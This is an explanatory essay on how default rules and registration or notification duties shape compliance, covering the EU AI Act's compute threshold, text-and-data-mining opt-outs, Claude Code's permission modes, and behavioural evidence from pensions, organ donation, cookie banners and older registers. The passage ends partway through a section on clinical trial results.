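# How default rules and registration burdens shape compliance with AI rules

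## What are default rules and registration duties?

A default rule is the rule or setting that applies when nobody chooses otherwise. A registration duty requires people or companies to enter themselves or their products on an official list. Many AI rules now rely on one or the other. Both attach consequences to doing nothing, but those consequences differ a great deal, as three cases from late 2026 show.

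The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Under *Article 52* of the Act, a company that plans to sell such a model in the European Union must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. If the company breaks this duty by staying silent, the Commission may still designate the model as a systemic-risk model once it finds out.

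Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to permit copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. The permission covers any work to which the copier has lawful access, unless the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use. If an author does nothing, perhaps because they have never heard of Article 4, others may copy the work for mining without asking. Whether mining includes training language models is in dispute before the EU's Court of Justice. Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on this question in November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, but found the referring court's questions about training hypothetical.

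The third case concerns the user of an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text to carry out a task. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can edit files, run commands and reach the network. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in current versions normally start in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users who would rather get a permission prompt, which asks for their consent before the agent acts, have to switch to Manual mode.

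If they do nothing, the company is in breach, the author's work can be copied and a machine decides the user's approvals. Each case raises the same questions about who must act, how burdensome that is and what happens if they don't. The burden is rarely just a fee. The term administrative burden covers the effort of learning about a rule, the work of complying with it and the stress of doing so.

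### Defaults and how to leave them

Lawyers borrowed the word "default" from computing and long had no settled vocabulary for the idea. Ayres (2012), in *Regulating Opt-Out*, divides the design of a contract rule into three questions. The first is whether the parties may change the rule. If they may not, it is a mandatory rule. The second is what applies if they may change the rule but say nothing, which is the default rule. The third is what they must do to get something else, and Ayres proposed calling the answer an altering rule.

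Under American law on the sale of goods, for example, a merchant's sale carries by default an implied warranty of "merchantability", roughly a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary use. The seller can exclude the warranty, but only if the contract mentions merchantability by name or uses one of a few other recognized forms, such as a sale "with all faults". This requirement to use particular words is the altering rule.

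An opt-in rule leaves people out of an arrangement unless they act to join, while an opt-out rule includes them unless they act to leave. Which label fits depends on the arrangement in question. Ayres mentions American telemarketing, where companies may call a household's landline unless the household signs up for do-not-call status. Signing up opts the household out of the calls and into the protection. Disputes over whether an AI rule is opt-in or opt-out often come down to which arrangement is meant, so it is safer to ask what happens to a person who does nothing.

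Copyright shows how much can change when lawmakers reverse a default. In *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, Bersh starts from the Berne Convention, which for more than a century has obliged its signatories to protect a work automatically from its creation, without any "formality" such as registration. An author who did nothing was protected, and a would-be copier had to ask permission. For text and data mining, Article 4 instead requires the author to act first, which Bersh argues reverses the old principle.

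Legislators cannot avoid choosing a default by leaving a matter open. A legal encyclopedia entry at FindLaw explains that if the law declined to fill the gaps in a contract, the default would be that the parties owe each other nothing on the missing terms. Likewise for AI, a country that passes no statute on text and data mining still has whatever rule its existing copyright law implies.

Altering rules deserve as much attention as defaults because they determine how much work it takes to opt out. They can be exact or loose. Under Article 4, a reservation must be made "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content that is publicly available online. In Ayres's terms, this is closer to an altering standard than to a strict altering rule, because an author cannot tell from the text alone exactly which words or file will be enough. When lawmakers want to discourage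 a choice without forbidding it, Ayres suggests making it laborious to opt out, which produces a sticky default, one that most people keep. Lawmakers may also choose a default that disadvantages the better-informed party, so that it must reveal information to opt out. Contract theorists call this a penalty default.

The duty to notify the Commission about a large model is a mandatory rule, so a developer cannot waive it or opt out of it. The developer can contest the classification that comes with the threshold by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The classification is a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party disproves it. Like a default, it holds unless somebody acts. But an author can reserve rights without anyone's agreement, whereas the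 developer has to persuade the Commission, which rejects arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated.

### Defaults in law and defaults in products

Legislation sets the author's default, while a company sets the agent user's. Both defaults determine what happens to a person who does nothing, and the same behavioural research is relevant to both, but they also differ in how quickly they can change and who may depart from them.

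A legal default binds people whether or not they have dealt with each other, and only a legislature or court can change it. A company can change a product default with a software update. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described the product's default as deliberately conservative: the agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had pinned a different setting kept it, although some would be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode remained opt-in for large business customers at first, but later versions made it the default on every plan. Users who had never opened the settings went from approving every command to approving very few, without making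 a decision.

A user can normally change a software setting alone, while changing a contract usually requires the consent of all parties. Ayres notes that one party can change some legal defaults alone. In some American states, for example, one participant's consent makes recording a telephone call lawful, while other states require consent from everyone on the call. An author can also make a reservation under Article 4 without anyone else's consent, so in this respect it works more like a software setting than a contract term.

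Software has altering rules too, and designers can make these fixed or adjustable. Ayres compares two Microsoft products of the time. Windows asked for confirmation before it moved a file to the recycle bin, and the user could not turn the question off. Outlook asked for confirmation before it opened an email attachment, but the user could untick a box to stop the question from appearing again. In Claude Code, the altering rule for a single session is a keystroke, and for all future sessions it is a line in a settings file. But if a project's own settings file contains the value that skips the permission checks, the program ignores that value and starts the session in Manual mode. An employer's administrator can also disable auto mode for a whole organization, so that a default for the employer becomes a mandatory rule for the staff.

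A single product may treat silence in opposite ways. When Claude Code runs inside an automated script, it starts in Manual mode unless the script's author has chosen otherwise, and it refuses any action that needs an approval nobody has given, so silence means no. In an interactive session in auto mode, silence means yes, provided the reviewing model lets the action through.

Legal and product defaults can also interact. A publisher who relies on machine-readable means to reserve rights uses a technical setting to carry out a legal act. If the website's software leaves that setting off, the legal default applies.

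### Why states keep registers

Default rules apply to people who have not chosen an alternative. Regulators use registers to find out which firms are operating, because they cannot inspect, warn or fine a firm they cannot identify.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company, property or type of good be known to a government agency before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. Following the scholar James Scott, Hadfield calls the result legibility, meaning that the state can see who and what is in its territory. Early states mapped plots of land and recorded who was responsible for each so that they could collect taxes. Rulers imposed surnames for related reasons, beginning in China in the fourth century BCE. Modern registers cover companies, doctors, lawyers, cars, pesticides, medical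 devices and offerings of securities. Registers of professionals are also a means of discipline, since an authority can end a career by removing someone's name.

AI strains this arrangement. A program that sorts X-ray images reaches the market as part of a medical device, from a manufacturer the authorities already know. But a general-purpose model may be used for almost anything, and its developer usually keeps its development a trade secret. Hadfield and two colleagues have proposed a national registry of the most advanced models because, in Hadfield's words, "you can't regulate what you can't see".

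### From registration to approval

Registration is the mildest of four official controls. The others, in order of increasing strictness, are notification, deemed approval and affirmative approval. An imaginary company that wants to release a product on 1 June can illustrate how they differ.

A registration duty requires a company to enter its details on an official list before it releases a product. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues explain that companies usually have to submit documents, often pay a fee, and update their registration when the facts change. Failure to register brings fines or other penalties. In the United States, people who agree to act for a foreign principal must register with the Department of Justice within ten days and before beginning the covered activity. A wilful violation can bring five years in prison.

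Under a notification duty, a company must tell the authority about an activity but does not need its consent to proceed. The AI Act's two-week notice is a duty of this kind, because Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for an answer. The notices also contribute to a public list, which the Commission must keep current, of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk.

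Deemed approval adds a waiting period. If the company files on 1 March and the authority has sixty days to object, the release becomes lawful at the end of April unless the authority has objected. Under affirmative approval, the company files the same papers but cannot release the product until the authority approves it, however long that takes.

| Control | Who must act first | If the company does nothing | If the authority does nothing |
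|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company, by entering itself or its product on a list | It operates unlawfully and risks penalties | The activity goes ahead |
| Notification | The company, by reporting the activity | It breaches the duty to report | The activity goes ahead |
| Deemed approval | The company, by filing and waiting | It may not start | The activity becomes lawful when the period ends |
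| Affirmative approval | The company, by applying | It may not start | The activity stays unlawful |

The company must act first at every level. The top two levels differ in that a regulator's failure to respond counts as consent under deemed approval and as refusal under affirmative approval.

A scheme's name is a poor guide to how much it requires. Guha and colleagues observe that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, and that some "registration" regimes work like licences. The American system for medical devices combines several levels of control. Every manufacturer must register and list its devices before selling them, but riskier devices face further controls, which can include approval before sale.

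### Which models, and whose duty

A register works only if companies can tell whether they belong on it. Guha and colleagues found that proposals for AI take two approaches, registering the most advanced models or registering systems that companies use in sensitive fields such as law enforcement. The first approach needs a measure of how advanced a model is, usually training compute, which is the total amount of calculation used to train the model.

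Training consists of running data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a duty applies. A chip that performed a million billion operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips running nonstop would take between eleven and twelve days. Reaching the threshold therefore takes a large, deliberate purchase of computing capacity. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, gives this as a reason for starting the time limit for compliance early, since training on this scale takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance.

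"Frontier model" is a looser term for the most advanced models of the day. Some writers define it as a highly capable model that could pose severe risks to public safety. Hadfield defines the frontier as the territory just beyond what the state can see. The EU's legislators used the term "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and tied it to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard changes as the technology advances, but the FLOP figure stays the same until someone amends it.

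The Act also separates those who supply AI from those who use it. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A firm that commissions a model from someone else and sells it under its own brand is therefore a provider too. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Anthropic is thus the provider of Claude Code, and a software firm in Lyon whose engineers work with it is a deployer. A hobbyist who runs the same agent at home is neither, because the definition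 of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act's duties for deployers therefore don't apply to the hobbyist, and what the agent may do on the home computer depends largely on the default mode Anthropic has chosen.

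## How strongly do defaults hold, and when do they fail?

The effect of a company's default depends on how many people keep it. Behavioural researchers have studied this for decades, mostly outside software, in pension plans, organ donor registers, bank accounts and shops. In some cases almost everyone kept the default. In one, three quarters of people abandoned it within a year, and a few defaults seem to have discouraged people from choosing the option they were meant to promote.

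### Why people stay

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, give three reasons people keep defaults: ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the preset option takes no work, while leaving it may require a form, a phone call or an evening of reading. Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. An employee whose company pays 3% of her salary into a pension by default may suppose that the benefits office judged 3% sensible. Endowment means that people treat the preset option as something they already have and judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it. Since losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, a change that brings some of each looks worse to them than it would to somebody without a preset option.

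If people stay with a default because they take it as advice, it should lose its effect when they distrust whoever set it, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this. If they stay because leaving is laborious, the altering rule, which determines how people can opt out, should matter more than who set the default.

In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) report experiments in Afghanistan that separated some of these explanations. They randomly assigned employees to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution did. After further experiments, they attributed most of the effect to the mental effort of thinking through savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits extra weight.

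### A switching-cost model

According to the effort explanation, a person leaves the default if the total gain they expect from the alternative (G) outweighs the effort of leaving (C), and otherwise stays.

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) finds that a switching cost of about $250, a usable figure for C, fits the behaviour of American employees in workplace pension plans. Earlier studies had arrived at thousands of dollars. Choukhmane's figure is smaller because workers who save nothing this year can save more later. They lose less by doing nothing than it seems, so a small switching cost is enough to explain why they do nothing.

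Suppose 100 employees have a default plan that is not exactly what any of them would pick. A better choice is worth $50 to 40 of them, $200 to 35 and $600 to 25. At a switching cost of $250, only the last 25 switch. If the employer simplifies the form and the cost falls to $100, 60 switch. If the cost is $700, nobody does. In the first case, 75 of the 100 keep a default that suits none of them exactly, though an observer might conclude from their staying that it suited them.

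With present bias, the same switching cost can deter people even when the gains are much larger. Suppose an employee would gain $20 a month for the next five years by switching, or $1,200 in all. The switch is worth its $250 cost. But if she counts anything that happens after today at half its value, switching today costs her the full $250 and brings gains that feel like $600, which leaves $350. Switching next month costs what feels like $125 and brings 59 months of gains that feel like $590, which leaves $465. So she decides to wait. The same reasoning applies each month, and she keeps waiting until too little time remains for the switch to be worthwhile. A deadline would solve this, because if today were her only chance, she would compare $350 with nothing and fill in the form.

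G in this model is the gain a person expects, which may be badly wrong. Much of the trouble with defaults starts there.

### Pensions

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) is the classic study. It used records from a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, an employer-run retirement account that employees pay into from their salary. Before 1 April 1998, employees had to sign up. From that date, the company enrolled every new hire who did not decline and put 3% of their salary into a low-risk money market fund. Employees could change the rate or the fund at any time.

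Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after automatic enrolment began with people hired in the year before, each group at 3 to 15 months in the job. Participation was 86% in the newer group and 37% in the older one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but that could not explain the difference, because two earlier groups, one that had to wait and one that gained early access, ended up with almost the same participation, about 49%. Automatic enrolment also narrowed the gaps between pay bands. Participation across them ranged from 13% to 68% before the change and from 80% to 95% after it.

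Some 76% of the new participants contributed exactly the default 3%, against about 10% of participants in the older groups, who most often chose 6%, the point at which the employer stopped matching contributions. Many of the new participants at 3% would otherwise have saved nothing. Madrian and Shea calculated that this would put 53% of all the new employees at 3%. The actual share was 65%, so roughly one new employee in eight would probably have picked another rate under the old system, but either did not bother to change the default or took it as the company's recommendation.

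The average contribution among participants therefore fell from 7.4% of pay to 4.4%. Multiplying each average by the participation rate gives average saving across all employees, including non-participants, of about 2.7% of pay before the default and 3.8% after. The default more than doubled participation and raised average saving across all employees by around one percentage point.

Participation also jumped in other plans, by between 26 and 91 percentage points in the earlier research that Laibson, Madrian and Choi reviewed. The model predicts that a default that fits people badly should hold fewer of them, because they have more to gain by leaving. A plan with an unusually high default fits this prediction. Laibson and Beshears (2025) studied an employer that enrolled people at 12% of income but matched only contributions above 12%, which made 12% a poor rate to stop at. A year after hire,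 25% were still there, compared with about half in plans with lower defaults. Those who stayed earned about a third less than their contribution rate would predict, so the default disproportionately held people for whom 12% of income was a lot of money.

### How much of the pension effect lasts

The early studies mostly measured employees who stayed with one firm for a short time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the effect lasts. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. The older method, which projects forward from first-year contributions and assumes that 85% of employees accept the yearly increases, gives an increase in saving of 2.6% of income, while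 their own fullest estimate is 0.6%.

Most of the difference comes from what people did later. Employees who weren't enrolled by default signed up or raised their contributions themselves, which closed much of the gap. Employees often refused the yearly increases. Across 21 plans, 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Staff turnover accounts for the rest. Many people left before they had the right to keep their employer's matching contributions, and employees leaving a job withdrew 42% of balances in cash.

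Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms make a small sample, and around 60% of employees in plans run by the investment company Vanguard reportedly accept the increases. When Choi and colleagues used those higher acceptance rates in their calculation, the estimate for the five firms with yearly increases rose by only 0.4 points. Choukhmane, studying more than 100 American plans and a British panel, also found large gains after 12 months and modest ones after 36, although automatic enrolment did make savings markedly less unequal. Reuter, reviewing recent studies, reports that employees finance part of the extra saving with debt, so some of the remaining gain may not be a real gain.

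Most people can stay with a default even when it has little effect on the final outcome, so anyone who judges a new opt-out rule by the share of people who remain in it after six months will tend to overestimate its effect.

### Organ donation

The most quoted numbers about defaults concern organ donation. Some countries treat everyone as a donor after death unless they have objected (opt-out, or presumed consent), while others count only people who agreed while alive (opt-in). *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) starts from a comparison of eleven European countries published in 2003. The average consent rate was 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries.

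The 98% counts everyone who did not opt out as consenting, including everyone who had never heard of the rule. A transplant also requires a death in suitable circumstances, trained staff, a coordination network and, in many countries, the family's agreement regardless of the default.

Dallacker and colleagues counted deceased organ donors in five countries that had switched from opt-in to opt-out (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales). Their model separated the effect of the switch from the trend over time. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year under either default, and they detected no further increase from the switch, either immediate or gradual.

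Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation between 2000 and 2023 with eighteen that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by an average of 1.21 per million people, or 7%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Living donors, who give an organ such as a kidney while alive, fell by 4.59 per million, or 29%. Surveys and experiments suggested a reason. People told about an opt-out system were more inclined to believe that it had solved the shortage, and less willing to give an organ themselves. In a comparison of 435 Germans and Austrians, the Austrians, who live under opt-out, were less willing to donate to friends and strangers but just as willing to donate to close family.

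Results varied widely around the averages. Argentina and Wales gained about five deceased donors per million people after switching to opt-out donation, while England lost about three. England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. Comparing them with countries that did not switch corrects for this only if the pandemic affected both groups about equally.

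Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, concluded from the earlier literature that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under presumed consent, though they called the default one factor among many. Dallacker and colleagues object that the earlier studies of countries over time did not allow for existing trends. I think their objection is the stronger point, because donation was already rising and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that rise to the new law.

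### What the averages can and cannot tell

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 participants. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when the choice was yes or no. But 10 comparisons found no clear effect, and 2 found that fewer people chose an option when it was the default. Hardly any of this variation was due to chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo.

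Ease made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence against the switching-cost model. Two coders rated how much ease was likely to matter in each study, and few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments vary that difficulty a great deal. Chile used to let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

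In four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), preselecting the desired option helped when people decided quickly but gave little or no advantage when they took longer.

Researchers also disagree about whether the published studies can be trusted as a group. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments may go unpublished and the published average may be too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found, if anything, that large effects were missing, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary so much. The dispute intensified in 2022 over "nudges", which include defaults and other changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Mertens and three co-authors had pooled 447 results and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for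 publication bias*, corrected the same data for missing studies and got 0.04. Another team got −0.01. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the corrected estimate was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues called the evidence undecided.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions how to interpret these corrections. Of the published effects, 91% are positive. The correcting models assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their average, so they attribute the missing negative effects to results that went unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired, and the data alone cannot show which is true. Even in the models that put the average effect near zero, the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. Maier and colleagues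 had already written that some nudges might work, and in *Rejoinder*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post replying to similar criticism, they agreed that the variation between studies is an important issue.

The pension result holds up despite this dispute, because a 49-point gap in one company's records does not depend on which experiments were published. But regulators can no longer assume there is a typical default effect that they could look up and apply. One warning comes from environmental policy, where *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title after correcting for publication bias.

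### Slippery defaults

Banks in the United States used to let customers with empty accounts keep paying by debit card and charged them a hefty fee each time, a service they called overdraft protection. In 2010 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reversed the default, so that customers got the service and paid its fees only if they asked for it. According to *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar 2020), 45% of frequent overdrafters, the customers the Federal Reserve had been most worried about, opted out of the new default. In *When Nudges Fail: Slippery Defaults* (2013), the law professor Lauren Willis argued that banks had talked customers out of it. The banks earned the fee only from customers who opted out, and they dealt with those customers every day.

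Pension providers have no comparable reason to talk employees out of saving. That difference explains much of the contrast, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also point to the costs customers face. They separate the mechanical cost of leaving a default, such as filling in a form, from the information cost, the effort of finding out whether leaving is a good idea. Most earlier writers assumed that both kinds keep people where they are. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that when the information cost is high, people may instead leave without finding out, which they call uninformed opt-out.

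An example with invented figures shows how this works in the switching-cost model. A customer expects to overdraw twice a year, on purchases worth $50 each to her, and the fee is $35. She expects to gain 2 × ($50 − $35) = $30. Ticking the box takes perhaps $1 worth of effort, so she ticks it. But she will actually overdraw ten times, on small purchases that she could easily put off and that are worth only $10 each to her, so she will lose 10 × ($35 − $10) = $250. Going through a year of statements would have shown her this, but it would have taken $60 worth of her time, and she thinks the decision is worth only $30. Her ignorance therefore leads her to leave the default rather than stay in it.

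If looking up her own record cost $5, she might well do it, and then she would stay with the default. Cheaper information can therefore make a default stickier, contrary to the usual account.

People can reasonably opt out of a default without being informed. Someone who accepts a shop's exclusion of the implied warranty without reading it may be right that the warranty isn't worth the effort of reading the exclusion. Uninformed opt-out can also happen without a bank's involvement. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar point out that employees leave even the 3% pension default over time. In one set of plans, 57% of those automatically enrolled had moved above it after 30 months. The two doubt that many of these employees had done the calculations needed to choose a good savings rate.

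### Making it harder to leave

Lawmakers who want a default to hold can follow Ayres's suggestion and make opting out more laborious, for example by requiring a separate signature, an extra disclosure or a conversation in person. A 2016 French law required people who did not want to donate their organs to submit a form and proof of identity.

This kind of friction deters people whether their reasons for leaving are good or bad. In the overdraft example, $40 worth of paperwork would keep the mistaken customer in the default and save her $250. It would also keep in a neighbour who really does overdraw only twice a year, understands the fee and would gain $30 by leaving. If a rule instead required the bank to show each customer how often she overdrew last year and what the fees would have been, the first customer would probably stay and the neighbour would leave.

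People may be able to leave a protective default set by law with one click, but companies often use altering rules that make their own defaults harder to leave. Mirza, Giardini and Buza (2025), in *How Can Governments Regulate Default Settings to Unlock User-Friendly Features?*, traced the route to Facebook's setting for data collected outside Meta's own services. Users had to go through five steps to reach the right page, then work out what each control did and log in again to confirm.

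### Cookie banners and Apple's tracking prompt

The European Union's cookie rules show how much the strength of a default can depend on who designs the request to change it. The ePrivacy Directive requires websites to ask before they use cookies, small files that can be used to track visitors across the web, except where the site needs them to work. The default is therefore no tracking, but websites designed the consent banners, and many profit when visitors agree. Some made agreeing quicker than refusing. Spain's data protection authority fined one company because visitors could not reject non-essential cookies with a single click.

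The banner also makes it harder to keep the default by doing nothing. Somebody who ignores a pension form keeps the default and carries on with the day, but somebody who ignores a banner that covers the page cannot read the article. If "accept" is the fastest way to remove the banner, the wish to avoid effort, which normally keeps people in the default, leads them out of it. Their clicks are weak evidence of whether they want tracking. Large numbers of people opt out uninformed, since few visitors will study a list of advertising partners in order to read one page.

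Apple's App Tracking Transparency also defaults to no tracking and interrupts the user with a question. But Apple requires the question and its operating system displays it in a standard form, so the app developer, who benefits when users agree, cannot hide the option to refuse behind a second screen. According to Mirza and colleagues, only 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide opted in.

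The two cases differ in other ways, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of design. An iPhone owner may regard one app's request differently from a newspaper's, and Apple words its question in a way that makes refusal attractive. Apple also has its own interest in the outcome, since it sells advertising, and competition authorities in France, Germany and Italy opened investigations into whether its conditions favoured its own business. Still, the comparison suggests that a protective default holds better when the party that wants people to opt out does not control how they are asked. The same question arises when an AI agent's developer writes the permission prompts for its own product.

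### Do companies behave like people?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals deciding about their own money, bodies or data. AI rules apply mostly to companies, and the mechanisms don't all apply equally well to them.

Effort does much less to keep a large firm in a default, because the firm can do the work once and reuse it. Suppose a lawyer charges $20,000 to draft a clause that excludes the implied warranty. Over a million sales, that is two cents per sale. A buyer who wanted the warranty back would have to bargain for it alone. This is why so many contracts exclude the warranty, and why Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar can treat mass opt-out by businesses as routine. Firms should also be less likely to see a default as an endorsement. A new employee may take a 3% default as advice, but a company's lawyers, whose job includes finding the alternatives, are unlikely to mistake a legal default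 for a recommendation.

Companies keep some defaults, though often for reasons that have little to do with inertia. When two firms negotiate a contract, either may hesitate to propose changing a default because of how the request will look. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar cite the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein's observation that such a request can mark a firm as likelier than expected to insist on its legal rights. The firm may therefore keep the default to avoid losing the other's trust, and hiring more lawyers may increase the distrust.

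Company size also matters. At a start-up with four engineers and no lawyer, the engineers have to learn about a rule in their spare time, much as employees have to learn about pensions. The company may stay inside a default or miss a duty because nobody there has heard of it. Staff at a large company can also behave like the individuals in the experiments. Engineers may leave a program in its default mode even if the legal department has read the whole software contract.

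The pension studies are also a poor guide to the duties of developers of the largest models. An employee who ignores a pension form still ends up with a lawful outcome, but a developer that ignores the AI Act's two-week notice requirement breaks the law. The people who decide whether to file are therefore weighing the burden of filing against the risk of a penalty, and doing so is their job. Research on inertia applies much better to the developer's users and to the authors whose work it may copy, because each of them has to do all the work of switching away from the default.

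## What did earlier registration duties achieve?

Many laws only require people to file a form, and no official judges the activity it describes, whereas drug regulators decide whether a company may sell its product. American law has imposed such filing duties on copyright owners, sponsors of clinical trials and owners of small companies, and European law imposed one on almost everybody who processed personal data. Filing rates ranged from 4% to 100%, depending on the duty and the group required to file. Three of the four duties no longer apply to most or all of the people who once had to file.

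### Copyright renewal

For most of the twentieth century, American authors had to act to obtain copyright and act again to keep it. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, a publisher who left the copyright notice off a book generally lost the rights in it. A work with a notice had 28 years of protection. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Compendium II* (1984), a manual of the Office's practice, owners could get a second term only by registering a renewal claim during the last year of the first. If nobody did, the work entered the public domain.

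Most copyright owners did not renew. Techdirt's *If Artists Don't Value Copyright On Their Works* cites figures from a book by William Patry for 1958 and 1959, when owners renewed copyright on 4% of works of art, 7% of books, 11% of periodicals, 35% of music and more than half of films.

The figure for books is too low. It comes from a study by Barbara Ringer of the Copyright Office, whose "books" category also included directories and gazetteers. A later count of books alone put the renewal rate at 26 to 33%, and Wilkin (2017), in *How Large Is the “Public Domain”?*, argued that people had fundamentally misunderstood Ringer's data. The New York Public Library's review of the records, described in Techdirt's *When Given The Choice, Most Authors Reject Excessively Long Copyright Terms*, fits the higher estimate, suggesting that 65 to 75% of rights holders in books from 1923 to 1964 did not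 renew.

Techdirt takes the low renewal rates to mean that most owners saw little value in their copyrights. That is probably true, since few books still earn money after 28 years. But some owners lost their copyrights because they forgot to renew, or had inherited them and never heard of the deadline. The owner of Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* failed to renew it in 1974, and for years many television stations showed it without paying. In the switching-cost model, owners with nothing to gain from renewing and owners who don't know what they could gain both do nothing, so the register doesn't show why a copyright lapsed.

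Congress removed the requirements one at a time. Works first copyrighted from 1978 had a single term with no renewal. Copyright notice became optional in 1989, when the United States joined the Berne Convention, and in 1992 Congress made renewal automatic for works from 1964 to 1977. Registration is now voluntary but has legal benefits. The owner of an American work must register before suing, and one who registers early can claim legal fees and damages set by statute, which helps explain why the authors' settlement with Anthropic covered only registered books.

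Abolishing renewal ended accidental losses of copyright, but it also removed a simple way to find out which works still had an interested owner. A book published in 1985 by an author who died in 1990 will stay in copyright until the end of 2060, whether or not anyone still collects royalties, and nobody has to keep an address on file in the meantime. A library that wants to put the book online but cannot trace the heirs must either leave it alone or risk a lawsuit. Lawyers call such books orphan works. Bills to limit the penalties for people who had searched diligently for an owner failed in Congress in 2006 and 2008.

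### Notifying regulators of data processing

The EU's 1995 data protection directive created a much broader duty. Under Article 18, an organisation had to notify its national data protection authority before it began any automated processing of personal data. The notice gave the organisation's name, the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients and any planned transfers outside the EU. The authority entered most of this in a public register. It examined in advance only processing that posed specific risks.

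Member states could waive filing for low-risk processing or for organisations that appointed an independent data protection official, and they used these options differently. A firm operating in several countries could therefore face a different form in each. The consequences of not filing also varied, and in the United Kingdom, processing personal data without a required register entry was a criminal offence.

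Nobody could calculate a reliable filing rate for the EU because no country had a separate list of everyone who processed personal data and should have filed. The European Commission's first review of the directive, in 2003, described compliance with its rules in general as very patchy and suggested that organisations saw little risk of getting caught.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, abolished the duty. Its recital 89 says that general notification imposed administrative and financial burdens but did not always improve the protection of personal data. The Commission had estimated the cost at €130 million a year, which is little when spread over all the EU's businesses. I think the failure to improve protection is the more damaging complaint, because an authority with a long list of organisations that all process payroll data has learned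 very little about where the risks are.

Under the GDPR, organisations instead keep their own records of processing and show them to the authority on request. The original text exempted those with fewer than 250 staff, unless their processing was risky or regular, or involved sensitive data. Organisations must also assess high-risk processing before they start, and consult the authority if they cannot reduce the risk enough. This concentrates the work on riskier processing, but authorities no longer have a list of organisations to ask for records.

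### Clinical trial results

Publication bias affects drug trials too, so doctors who read only published trials may think a drug works better than it does. Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the last measurement of the main outcome. The requirement covers trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists exclusions including the earliest drug trials, feasibility studies of devices and purely observational research.

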